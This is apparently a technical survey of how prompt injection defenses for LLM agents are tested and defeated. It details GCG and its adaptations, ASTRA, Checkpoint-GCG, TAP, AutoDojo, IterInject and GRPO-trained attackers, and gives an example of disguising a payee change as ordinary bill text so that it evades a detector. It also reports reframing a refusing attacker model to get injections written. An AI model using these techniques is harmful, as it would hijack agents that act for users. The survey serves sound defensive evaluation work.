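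Manual review catches tricks that the scoring's designers didn't anticipate. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none exploited a weakness in the scoring. When there are too many to check by hand, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each case instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is a real success.

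Researchers can also use one score to guide the search and report a different one. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini's ratings to guide the search, then ran each finished injection six more times and measured the attack success rate with AgentDojo's state checks. The fresh runs matter because an injection can score well during the search by luck.

With this separation, the judge's false positives cannot inflate the reported ASR, but they can lower it. The search by Hofer and colleagues stopped once an injection's average rating passed a threshold, so a false positive could end the search before it found a working injection. They expect a better-calibrated judge would make the attack substantially stronger. A low ASR from a search with a poor judge is therefore weak evidence that the defense is robust, even if state checks confirm every reported success.

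## Attacks that use the model's gradients

An attacker who has the target model's weights can use its gradients to generate an injection automatically, as attackers did with images. Attackers usually use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues devised in 2023 to jailbreak chatbots. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* that GCG has since become a standard test of robustness. Developers of prompt injection defenses have cited its low success rates as evidence that their defenses work.

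### How GCG works

GCG leaves the malicious instruction alone and changes a string of filler tokens next to it. The attacker first chooses a target output, meaning the words with which the model's reply would begin if it obeyed. GCG then looks for filler that makes those words more likely. Let x be the whole input, including the filler, and let y₁, …, yₘ be the tokens of the target output. The loss is:

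L(x) = −Σ_{j=1}^{m} log P(y_j | x, y₁, …, y_{j−1})

Each term uses the probability that the model assigns to one target token, given the input and the target tokens before it. The loss is close to zero when the model is almost certain to produce the target output. If the target output has three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss is −ln(0.009), or about 4.7. If new filler raises the first probability to 0.10, the loss falls to about 3.1. The model will probably still reply with something else, but the attacker can see that the change helped.

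Nobody can try every possible filler. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 25 positions allow 10¹²⁵ different strings. GCG therefore changes one token at a time, in a cycle:

1. It writes each filler token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and the rest are 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list gives every token in the vocabulary a number, which estimates how the loss would change if that token took the position.
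2. At each position, it shortlists the tokens with the largest estimated fall in loss, often 256 of them.
3. It draws a batch of candidates at random from the shortlists, often 512. Each candidate replaces a single token.
4. It runs the model on every candidate and computes the actual loss.
5. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts again.

The cycle repeats until the model produces the target output or the attack reaches its iteration limit, typically 500. Step 4 is necessary because the gradient can badly misestimate the effect of swapping a whole token. The method is greedy because it always takes the best swap currently available, even if another would lead to a better string later.

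### Adapting GCG to agents

A jailbreak has largely succeeded once a chatbot begins to comply, but an attack on an agent has to produce a tool call with the right arguments. Hofer and colleagues found that the exact call is a poor target output to optimize for, because it takes many tokens and a small syntax error breaks it. They instead used an affirmative sentence in which the agent says it will carry out the injection task, and had a language model write one for each task. In a small trial on Qwen3-4B, attacks targeting the affirmative sentence succeeded in about 13% of attempts, compared with about 5% for the exact call.

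Hofer and colleagues also split the filler, putting 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it, whereas GCG normally puts it all after. On AgentDojo's office tasks, this split succeeded in about 14% of attempts, compared with about 8% when all 30 tokens came before the instruction and about 3% when they all came after.

Another problem is that GCG optimizes tokens, but an attacker can plant only text. The agent's software converts the text back into tokens and may divide it differently. For example, if GCG put the tokens "re" and "hearsal" side by side, the software might read them as the single token "rehearsal", and the filler might stop working. Hofer and colleagues therefore converted each candidate to text and back, and rejected it if the tokens had changed. They also allowed only printable ASCII characters, so that the filler would pass unchanged through the data formats that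 carry tool output.

### Rewriting the loss for each defense

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, used GCG and related attacks against eight defenses. They took 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that starts just after a tool returns text containing the injection. In half the cases the injected task is a single action that harms the user, such as a payment, and in the other half it is to fetch private data and then send it to the attacker. One of the two agents ran on Vicuna-7B, with tool-calling instructions in its prompt, and the other on Llama3-8B, which had been trained on tool calls. The attacker had the weights of the agent and of any detector, and knew all the prompts.

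Four of the defenses needed no new loss, because GCG could run directly on the defended agent. These were a warning to ignore commands in tool output, delimiters, prompt sandwiching, and fine-tuning on injections that the agent had resisted. For the other four, Zhan and colleagues changed the objective:

- **Two detectors.** One was a fine-tuned classifier, and the other was a language model asked whether the text contained an injection. The attack added a second loss, which falls as the detector becomes more confident that the text is harmless, and minimized α × L_agent + (1 − α) × L_detector with α = 0.5. The classifier divides text into different tokens from the agent, so for that defense the attack alternated between the two losses, one step at a time.
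- **A perplexity filter.** This blocks text that a language model finds improbable, and GCG's filler is usually gibberish. Zhan and colleagues switched to AutoDAN, a related method that builds the string from left to right and favors readable text.
- **Paraphrasing.** A second model rewords the tool output, which destroys the exact tokens that GCG relies on. The attack first found a string that made the agent obey. It then found another string that made the paraphrasing model reproduce the injection with the first string intact.

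With no defense, plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defense tested on either agent. (Zhan and colleagues tried delimiters and prompt sandwiching only on Vicuna.) Averaged over the defenses, the results were:

| Agent and injection task | ASR per case, plain injection | ASR per case, adaptive attack |
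|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, direct harm | 39% | 90% |
| Vicuna-7B, data theft | 33% | 68% |
| Llama3-8B, direct harm | 5% | 87% |
| Llama3-8B, data theft | 2% | 57% |

Data theft was harder because the attack optimized each string only for the agent's first action, and the agent still had to send the data afterward.

In a separate comparison, the new objectives made the attacks more successful. Strings that GCG had optimized on the undefended Vicuna agent succeeded in 24% of cases against the perplexity filter, while the AutoDAN strings succeeded in 76%. Against paraphrasing on the Llama agent, the ASR rose from 8% to 54%. The classifier flagged 61% of plain injections on each agent, but only 1% of the adaptive ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

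The table may understate how well the defenses work, because it compares a plain injection with an optimized one, and optimization would have raised the ASR on an undefended agent too. Zhan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 16 AgentDojo cases with the Llama agent. GCG succeeded in nine cases with no defense and in seven with the warning prompt, and the two-loss version succeeded in five with the language-model detector. Both defenses may therefore have helped a little, though 16 cases are too few to be sure. Zhan and colleagues did not measure utility, so their results don't show whether the defenses made the agent less useful.

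### Better starting points

The fine-tuned defenses StruQ and SecAlign were harder to break with GCG. SecAlign's developers reported almost no successful attacks. Two groups then got far higher success rates, mainly by starting GCG from a better string.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, used the model's internal structure to find one. A language model contains attention heads, often more than a thousand. For each token the model generates, every head spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, which determines how much the head draws on each of them. If all the weight fell on the injected instruction, the model would have no other instruction to follow. For a head h, Pandya and colleagues therefore define the loss:

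L_h(x) = 1 − Σ_{j ∈ J} A_h(j)

Here J is the set of positions of the injected instruction, and A_h(j) is head h's attention weight on position j. The full loss is a weighted sum over heads. A head gets more weight in the sum if small changes in its attention strongly affect the probability of the target output, and the least influential 75% of heads are excluded. The attack, called ASTRA, minimizes this loss for most of its 500 steps using GCG's token-swapping method, then runs ordinary GCG from the resulting string.

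Pandya and colleagues tested ASTRA on 40 cases from SecAlign's own evaluation, which involves no tools. The injected instruction is to print "Hacked", and the attack succeeds if the reply begins with that word.

| Filler tokens before + after the instruction | Llama-3-8B: GCG | Llama-3-8B: ASTRA | Mistral-7B: GCG | Mistral-7B: ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 5 + 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
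| 10 + 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 15 + 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

The figures are ASR per case against SecAlign. ASTRA beat GCG in every row, but ordinary GCG also improved greatly with more filler. Five tokens in front of the instruction more than doubled its ASR on Llama. SecAlign's developers had tested only the arrangement in the first row. Because all the extra tokens went in front, the table cannot separate the effects of filler length and position. The trial by Hofer and colleagues, which kept the total at 30 tokens, suggests that position matters.

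StruQ was weaker. GCG alone broke 23 of the 40 cases on Llama and 28 on Mistral, and ASTRA brought the totals to 31 and 38.

Yang and colleagues' attack, Checkpoint-GCG, finds starting strings for GCG by attacking copies of the model saved during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps, and the developer can save a copy, called a checkpoint, after each one. The early checkpoints are still about as vulnerable as the undefended model. Checkpoint-GCG runs GCG on an early checkpoint until it finds a suffix that works, then uses that suffix as the starting string on a later checkpoint, and continues until it reaches the finished model. Neighboring checkpoints have similar weights, so each suffix should need only small changes.

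On 50 cases of the same "Hacked" task, the ASR per case against SecAlign was:

| Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

The middle column shows that longer running time alone does not explain Checkpoint-GCG's success. The number of checkpoints mattered. In a 20-case trial on the Llama model, the attack succeeded every time with 64 checkpoints but only 20% of the time with five.

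Checkpoint-GCG assumes that the attacker has the saved checkpoints, the final weights and the full prompt. Normally only the developer has all of these, and Yang and colleagues present the method as an audit for developers to run before release. They also tested a version for outsiders without the checkpoints, which imitates them by blending the weights from before and after fine-tuning in different proportions. With 51 such blends, the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 cases on the Llama model. An attacker could realistically have both sets of weights when a defended model is built on a public one and its developer publishes the weights.

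An outsider can also prepare the attack on a different model. Yang and colleagues used Checkpoint-GCG to find a universal suffix on their SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B, then tried it on the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, which Meta had trained and released separately. The suffix worked in 63.9% of cases with no further optimization, whereas a suffix from ordinary GCG never worked. However, the two models are closely related, and suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen models did not transfer at all.

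### What the gradient contributes

Pandya and colleagues also asked why ordinary GCG had done so badly against SecAlign. They ran it on 50 cases alongside an otherwise identical version that filled the shortlists with random tokens. Single runs varied widely with the starting string, but the two versions reached about the same loss when averaged over several runs, so the gradient added almost nothing to the search.

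Hofer and colleagues found the same with agents. On the Slack and office cases, random proposals succeeded in about 33% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, and gradient-guided ones in about 25%. They suggest that the loss varies too irregularly from token to token for a local estimate to help much.

This makes white-box access less important than GCG's name implies. An attacker who proposes candidates at random needs only the loss of each one, which black-box access to output probabilities would be enough to compute. Keeping the weights private may therefore give little protection against this kind of search if the developer exposes those probabilities.

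GCG was also fairly weak against agents with no defense. Across 80 AgentDojo cases, Hofer and colleagues measured an ASR per attempt of 23.0% on Qwen3-4B when they optimized the filler for each case, and 24.1% with universal filler. The bare instruction, with no filler, succeeded about 25% of the time on Slack, about 20% in the banking setting and almost never in the other two, an average of roughly 11%. GCG thus about doubled the success rate of the bare instruction, and a search in which a language model rewrote the injection succeeded nearly twice as often as GCG.

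Attackers who cannot query a commercial model cheaply might optimize an injection on an open model and reuse it. Hofer and colleagues tested this by taking 20 cases in which GCG had worked on Qwen3-4B and trying the same injections on seven other models. On Qwen3-32B, the ASR per attempt was 24.7% for filler made for a single case and 36.0% for universal filler. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ASR stayed below 2% for both kinds. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly more vulnerable, at 1.9% for single-case filler and 7.7% for universal filler. The rates for an arbitrary injection would probably be lower, because the test used only injections that had already worked on Qwen3-4B.

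These results fit those of Yang and colleagues, whose suffixes also transferred only to a close relative of the source model. However, Hofer and colleagues optimized on a single source model, and they say that using several at once might improve transfer. A commercial model that ignores filler made for Qwen may still follow an injection written specifically for it.

### What a failed GCG run shows

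The experiments on SecAlign show that a failed attack can make a defense look stronger than it is. Ordinary GCG succeeded in all 50 of Yang and colleagues' cases on the undefended Llama-3-8B, so it passed the basic check of working without the defense. Against SecAlign it succeeded in at most 12%, and a careful developer could have concluded that the training had removed most of the vulnerability. But Checkpoint-GCG then found working suffixes in 88% of the cases. The training had mostly made such suffixes harder for GCG to find from its usual starting string, much as obfuscated gradients once made adversarial images harder for attackers to find.

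A failed run therefore shows only that one search failed, with its particular starting string, filler positions, target output and number of steps. The test setup can also change the result considerably. Using 500 steps of GCG against StruQ on Llama-3-8B, Pandya and colleagues broke 57.5% of cases, while Yang and colleagues broke 26%. The two groups used differently trained copies of the model.

Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. Of the twelve defenses they tested, they used gradients only against RPO, which adds an optimized prompt to protect a model from jailbreaks. The gradient attack reached an ASR of 96% against RPO, and a reinforcement learning attack reached 98%. They attacked the prompt injection defenses only with other methods.

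GCG is still worth running on a fine-tuned model if the developer also tries settings other than the defaults. Pandya and colleagues recommend random starting strings instead of a fixed one, and it is easy to add filler on both sides of the instruction. The developer can also save checkpoints during training and run the stronger attack before releasing the model.

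## Attacks in which a language model searches for injections

A language model can write injections in ordinary prose and revise them after seeing how the target responds. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights or output probabilities, so the method also works on commercial models. Most of these attacks developed from methods for jailbreaking chatbots.

### Rewriting and tree search

Patrick Chao and colleagues published one of the simplest methods, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in 2023. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer. The attacker model then uses the answer and score to improve the prompt. However, repeatedly revising one prompt can stop producing progress. For example, if the first prompt imitates a system warning and the target never obeys such warnings, the attacker model may use all its queries rewording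 the warning.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Anay Mehrotra and colleagues developed from PAIR, refines several prompts at once. In each round, the attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt. TAP discards revisions that have drifted off topic, tests the rest on the target, and keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next round.

Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP to agents. They dropped the off-topic check, which did not help with injections, and gave the attacker model a catalog of approaches, such as posing as an authority. Each search began with three injections. In each round, the attacker model wrote three revisions of every surviving injection, and the search kept at most eight. The search went at most five levels deep, so a full search tested roughly 100 injections.

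GPT-5, as the attacker model, ran four searches for each of the 80 AgentDojo cases. The attack success rate per attempt on Qwen3-4B was 44.6% for injections optimized for a single case and 45.2% for universal ones. With GPT-5 as the target, the rates were 4.5% and 4.7%. Over the four searches, however, at least one attack on GPT-5 succeeded in about 14% of cases with single-case injections and in 30% with universal ones. The single-case injections thus worked on fewer cases, but succeeded more consistently on those cases.

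Different kinds of injection worked on the two targets. On Qwen3-4B, a crude message claiming system authority often worked on the first try. GPT-5 mostly ignored such messages and continued with the user's task, so the injections that succeeded against it fitted into that task. One was disguised as payment details on a bill the user had asked the agent to read. GPT-5 said the account number looked wrong and asked for confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan. Another presented the malicious action as a required step before creating the user's calendar event. Many other attacks failed because GPT-5 asked a clarifying question instead of acting, even when the injection told it not to ask.

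Hofer and colleagues prepared the universal injections on 18 cases from three of AgentDojo's settings, leaving out the travel agency. Against Qwen3-4B, the injections worked almost as well on travel tasks as on tasks from the sample. Against GPT-5, they never worked on travel tasks, although they worked on new combinations of tasks in the other three settings. An attacker facing a strong model may therefore need to know roughly what kind of agent will read the injection.

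TAP was also faster than GCG. A single-case search took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 hours with GCG, and a universal search took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 hours with GCG. These times do not reflect the cost of the calls to GPT-5.

### Evolutionary search

Nasr and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidates and makes new ones by altering those already in it. Their version has a controller, which manages the pool, and two language models, a mutator and a critic. It works as follows:

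1. The controller picks some injections from the pool.
2. The mutator reads them, along with what happened when the agent saw them, and writes new versions.
3. The attacker runs the defended agent on each new version.
4. The critic reads the agent's output and rates from 1 to 10 how close the agent came to carrying out the injection task.
5. The controller adds the new versions to the pool and decides which candidates to keep, preserving some variety as well as high scores.

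The variety matters because revising a high-scoring injection may never produce one that works. Suppose the stranger attacking the choir assistant has five versions of a note about rehearsal arrangements, each rated 7, and a fake delivery-failure notice rated 4. A controller that kept only the top five would discard the notice. If the assistant never sends mail in response to a rehearsal note, revising the remaining five would fail, while a revision of the notice might have worked.

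One successful injection from this search got past prompt sandwiching by presenting the attacker's actions as an access check that the agent had to pass before doing the user's task. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool output, which gives little protection here because the malicious steps appear to serve that request. In a separate search, Hofer and colleagues found that the same approach worked on GPT-5.

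### Searching on a small budget

The evolutionary search could use up to 800 queries on a case. Ma and colleagues designed AutoDojo to get by with six rounds and one new injection per round. For each injection task and each place where the attacker can write, it keeps a ranked list of injections. The list starts with existing attacks: AgentDojo's static injections, TopicAttack, which fakes a conversation that drifts from the user's topic to the attacker's, and the output of RLHammer, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. Each round has three steps:

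- **Diagnosis.** The attacker model, normally Gemini-3.1-Pro, sees the five best injections, how often each succeeded, and the document around them. It works out why some did better than others and what kind of defense is probably active, then recommends a direction.
- **Generation.** The attacker model writes one new injection. It usually changes a single element of a leading entry, combines two entries, or rewrites one to match the wording of the document. Its instructions describe several styles, including fluent prose, a transcript and an entry shaped like a record. If recent changes have stopped helping, it has to switch style.
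- **Scoring.** AutoDojo inserts the injection, runs the agent on the user tasks that read that document, and counts the successes.

Ma and colleagues argue that a few rounds are enough because the attacker model reasons about each change, whereas a conventional genetic algorithm alters candidates at random. Their results against the detector PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini partly support this. The ASR per case was already 26.0% after two rounds, and it rose to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. In the travel setting, though, most of the improvement came after the sixth round. Requiring one injection to work for many user tasks also limited the attack in that setting. When the attacker model optimized for each user task separately, the ASR on travel rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

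Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIArena* that a plain injection rarely gets past a strict defense, so a search that begins with one gets almost no useful feedback. Their attacker model therefore first rewrites the plain injection in ten prepared styles, such as an author's note or a system update, and the attack tries every version. If none succeeds, the attack picks one version in each style at random and refines all ten. The attacker model makes an injection subtler if the defense caught it and more commanding if the target ignored it. If the reason for the failure is unclear, it guesses from the response. Each rewrite replaces the previous version even if it did no better, so this attack, unlike AutoDojo, does not select for high scores.

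They tested the attack on 13 datasets of question answering, summarization, code completion and similar tasks, in which the target reads a text but has no tools. The injection task was to add a phishing link or an advertisement to the answer, or to report a fake error or lapsed subscription. Qwen3-4B served as the attacker model and, by default, as the target. The averages for some of the defenses were:

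| Defense | Utility | ASR, plain injection | ASR, fixed template | ASR, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 11% | 4% | 86% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 22% | 79% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 37% | 22% | 58% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 4% | 7% | 21% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

PISanitizer and DataFilter remove suspected injections from the text. SecAlign++ is a model trained with the Meta-SecAlign method. Attention Tracker flags text based on the model's attention patterns. Its near-perfect result means little because it also blocked most harmless inputs.

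The search had at least ten tries at each case and stopped at the first success, while the static attacks had one, so some of the increase comes from the extra tries rather than from adaptation. An LLM judge decided which tries succeeded, and each extra try adds another chance of a false positive. Geng and colleagues checked 100 verdicts by hand and found 98 correct. On one long-document dataset, the search succeeded in only 2% of cases against SecAlign++ despite all its tries, so false positives were probably rare there.

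AgentVigil (Zhun Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to divide its attempts between injection templates that have done well and templates it has explored less. It alters the templates with general-purpose edits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *IterInject* that such edits don't take into account why an attempt failed. Their program labels each attempt as successful, partly successful, detected or ignored, adds an explanation, and gives the attacker model the full history. After a batch of failures, it also generates a new template suited to the most common kind of failure. On 510 AgentDojo cases with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the attack success rate was 32.9% for the benchmark's own injections, 39.2% for AgentVigil and 47.8% for IterInject. With GLM-5.1 as the agent, AgentVigil was slightly ahead of IterInject, at 18.2% to 17.5%.

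Their other experiments show how much a search's success depends on its starting point. They ran 120 InjecAgent cases, each with a single harmful action as the injection task, on Qwen3.5-27B. Plain injections never succeeded. Repeatedly revising them raised the ASR to 18%, using the prepared templates without revision raised it to 24%, and combining templates with revision raised it to 67%. A developer who tests a defense by revising only a plain injection could therefore miss most of the vulnerable cases, much as GCG failed to find most of SecAlign's weaknesses when it started from its usual string.

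### Weak and unwilling attacker models

The choice of attacker model can change the result as much as the choice of defense. Hofer and colleagues repeated their TAP experiments with GPT-5-mini in place of GPT-5 as the attacker model and kept everything else the same:

| Target | Injection | ASR per attempt, GPT-5-mini attacking | ASR per attempt, GPT-5 attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Single-case | 36.6% | 44.6% |
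| Qwen3-4B | Universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | Single-case | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | Universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger attacker model helped moderately with single-case injections and far more with universal ones. Hofer and colleagues explain that a universal injection has to work in many contexts, but GPT-5-mini tended to settle on wording that suited particular tasks. A tester using only GPT-5-mini might have concluded that Qwen3-4B was fairly resistant to universal injections, when it was as vulnerable to them as to single-case ones.

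Refusals can produce the same mistake. Developers train many commercial models not to help with attacks, so a model may decline to write injections. Hofer and colleagues saw this when they used GPT-5-mini as the attacker model. Some refusals broke the output format that the search program expected, which left an empty injection. Others kept to the format but put a polite refusal where the injection should have been. The model also wrote injections that warned the target that the text was a malicious injection and that it should not trust what followed.

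At first, about 37% of searches ended with an empty injection and 10% with a written refusal. Hofer and colleagues then described the work to the attacker model as a defensive security assessment in an isolated environment. They also told the judge to give the lowest scores when the target refused, which steered the search away from wording that provoked refusals. Empty injections fell to 2% and written refusals rose to 21%, so the combined share fell from about 47% to 23%. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini, so some of its advantage in the table may come from willingness rather than skill.

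When the attacking model refuses to write an injection, a program that computes the attack success rate (ASR) counts the search as a failed attack, which lowers the measured ASR. If half of a tester's searches end in refusals and 40% of the real injections succeed, the measured ASR is 20% instead of 40%.

Running the same search on the undefended model may not reveal that the attacker model is refusing to write injections. The search often succeeds early against an undefended target because one branch produces a usable injection, so refusals in other branches make no difference. Against a well-defended target the search runs longer, which gives the attacker model more chances to refuse. A tester can check for refusals by reading the final injections and counting how many are real attempts.

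Ma and colleagues found that the attacker model mattered much less in AutoDojo. Against PIGuard, Gemini-3.1-Pro reached an ASR of 28.0%, DeepSeek-v4-Flash 26.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Pro 24.9%. AutoDojo's starting injections and list of styles may make up for differences in skill, since the attacker model does not have to invent an approach. Another possible explanation is that all three models are good enough for the task. The experiment did not include a weak attacker model comparable to GPT-5-mini, so it does not contradict the results with TAP.

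### AutoDojo against detectors

Ma and colleagues tested four detectors on 389 AgentDojo cases. PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI are small classifiers that score each sentence of a tool's output, and the software deletes the sentences they flag. DataFilter is a fine-tuned language model that reads the user's request and the tool output and returns the output without the suspected injection. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the results were:

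| Detector | Utility | ASR per case, static | ASR per case, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |

PIGuard does best of the four detectors on the static test, but under AutoDojo its ASR is nearly twice ProtectAI's. Both detectors lower the agent's utility by about 20 points because they also delete harmless sentences that it needs. In the banking setting, PIGuard did much worse than its average, reducing AutoDojo's ASR only from 67.4% to 56.3%.

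In one of the banking cases, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker can write in that file and wants the payment sent elsewhere. The static injection is a message addressed to the AI model, and PIGuard deletes nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version looks like the rest of the bill, with a small outstanding fee and a notice that the payee's account has changed. PIGuard finds no sentence that reads as an instruction and lets the whole text through. The agent then pays the attacker and reports the bill settled.

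The large increases on GPT-4o-mini do not occur on every model. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 8.7% of cases with no defense and in no more than 5.1% with any of the four detectors. PIGuard's static ASR of 0.0% was still misleading on this model, but there were fewer successful attacks for the detector to prevent.

AutoDojo did worse than the static template in the top two rows of the table. The gap was wider on Gemini-2.5-Flash with no defense, where the static template succeeded in 50.4% of cases and AutoDojo in 34.7%. This is partly because blunt commands work well on an undefended model. AutoDojo tends to write subtler text, which is better at passing a filter but less effective at getting an agent to act. A real attacker would use the blunt command, but AutoDojo has to return a newly written injection because Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what new injections add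 to existing ones.

### Tasks that leave the action to outside content

An agent's vulnerability also depends on what the user asks for. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much each request leaves to text that an outsider might have written. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address with the new address included. Others name the action but leave the details to outside content, such as paying the bill in a certain file. A few leave the action itself open, such as doing everything on a to-do list at some web address.

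With no defense, the static template succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of cases in which the user specified everything, 63.9% in which details were open, and 87.5% in which the action was open. The corresponding figures on Gemini-2.5-Flash were 36.2%, 54.6% and 83.3%. PromptGuard left this pattern almost unchanged. DataFilter, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the static ASR sharply in all three categories, but under AutoDojo the differences came back. On GPT-4o-mini, the ASR per case was:

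| Detector, under AutoDojo | Everything specified (127 cases) | Details open (238 cases) | Action open (24 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |

Ma and colleagues explain that when the user has the model take its instructions from a document, the attacker can disguise the injection as part of the document's normal content, so a detector has little to flag. System-level defenses largely avoided this problem.

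The 24 cases in the last column come from only four user tasks, three in the Slack setting and one in banking, so something peculiar to those tasks could explain part of the difference. Ma and colleagues also ran the analysis on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, which has 12 tasks of this kind and 114 cases. In its coding and shopping settings, the ASR reached 77.8% when the action was open and never exceeded 25.4% when the user specified everything. The pattern did not hold in the third setting, everyday assistance, where GPT-4o-mini with no defense was vulnerable in more than 66% of cases in every category. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent made similar tool calls there whatever the user asked, and so came across injections about equally often.

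Open-ended requests make up only 6% of the AgentDojo cases in this test, so they have little effect on the overall attack success rate. If an agent protected by PIGuard mostly receives such requests, its attack success rate could be far higher than the overall 28.0%.

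## Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning

A search like TAP or AutoDojo leaves the attacker model unchanged, so a new search on another case takes about as much work as the last one. Reinforcement learning uses each attempt on the target to adjust the attacker model's weights, making it more likely to write what worked and less likely to write what failed. The trained model can then attack new cases without a fresh search.

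Most of the attacker's queries therefore go into training, which happens once. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker model with 15,000 queries, making ten passes through 100 cases with 15 injections per case. After that, trying a new injection took one query. The tree search it was compared with used about 48 queries per case, so at ten tries per case the trained attacker uses fewer queries in total, including training, after roughly 400 cases.

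### How GRPO trains an attacker

The main attacks of this kind use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. For each training case, the attacker model writes a group of G injections, x₁ to x_G. A program runs the target on each one and assigns a reward rᵢ, which is 1 if the target carries out the injection task and 0 if it does not. GRPO then gives each injection an advantage, which measures how it did compared with the rest of its group:

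Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training adjusts the weights to increase this objective:

J = (1/G) × Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability that the updated attacker model π would write xᵢ, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. Increasing J makes injections with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The clip function keeps each update small. With ε = 0.2, a successful injection adds nothing more to J once it has become 20% more likely. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from the original model π_ref.

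Suppose the stranger trains an attacker model against the choir assistant. The model writes ten notes, and one gets the assistant to send the remark about flat tenors. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The successful note has an advantage of (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3, and each failed note has an advantage of (0 − 0.1)/0.3 ≈ −0.33. The update makes the successful note considerably more likely and each failed note slightly less likely.

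If all ten notes fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The ten runs then give the attacker no information about what to write, but the penalty still pulls it back toward the model it started from.

Strong defenses make groups with no successful injection common. If one injection in 1,000 succeeds, a group of ten contains a success only about 1% of the time, and the attacker learns nothing from the other 99% of groups. Researchers call this reward sparsity. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that plain GRPO reached an ASR of about 60% against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B. Against commercial models and models with built-in defenses, the ASR stayed near zero even after long training. A developer who tested only with plain GRPO could have reported that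 the defense withstood an attacker trained specifically against it.

### Training on an easy target as well

Wen and colleagues found that training an attacker on an easy model before moving to a hard one failed, because the attacker learned habits specific to the easy model and still earned almost no reward on GPT-4o. Partway through training on the easy model, however, it occasionally wrote an injection that also worked on a robust model. Their attack, RL-Hammer, therefore trains on both models at once. An injection earns the full reward if it works on both models and a partial reward if it works on only one.

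Suppose each target counts for half of the reward. Of ten notes, three work on an undefended assistant, and one of those also works on the defended one. The rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and seven zeros, which give advantages of about 2.4, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.6. If the defended assistant had resisted all ten, the model could still have learned from the three successes on the undefended one. In practice, training with an all-or-nothing reward was much slower, and the final attacks were substantially weaker.

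Wen and colleagues also removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, because even a small one (β = 0.01) made the attacks noticeably worse. They rewarded the attacker only if it enclosed the injection in predefined markers, because it otherwise tended to write very long, repetitive text.

The attacker was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the original version of the same model served as the easy target. Training used 310 cases from InjecAgent, with eight injections per case and 40 passes, or about 99,000 injections for each attacker. On 100 other cases, the ASR per case was:

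| Trained on, besides the easy target | Meta-SecAlign-8B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Claude-4-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 98% | 11% | 0% | 4% | 11% |
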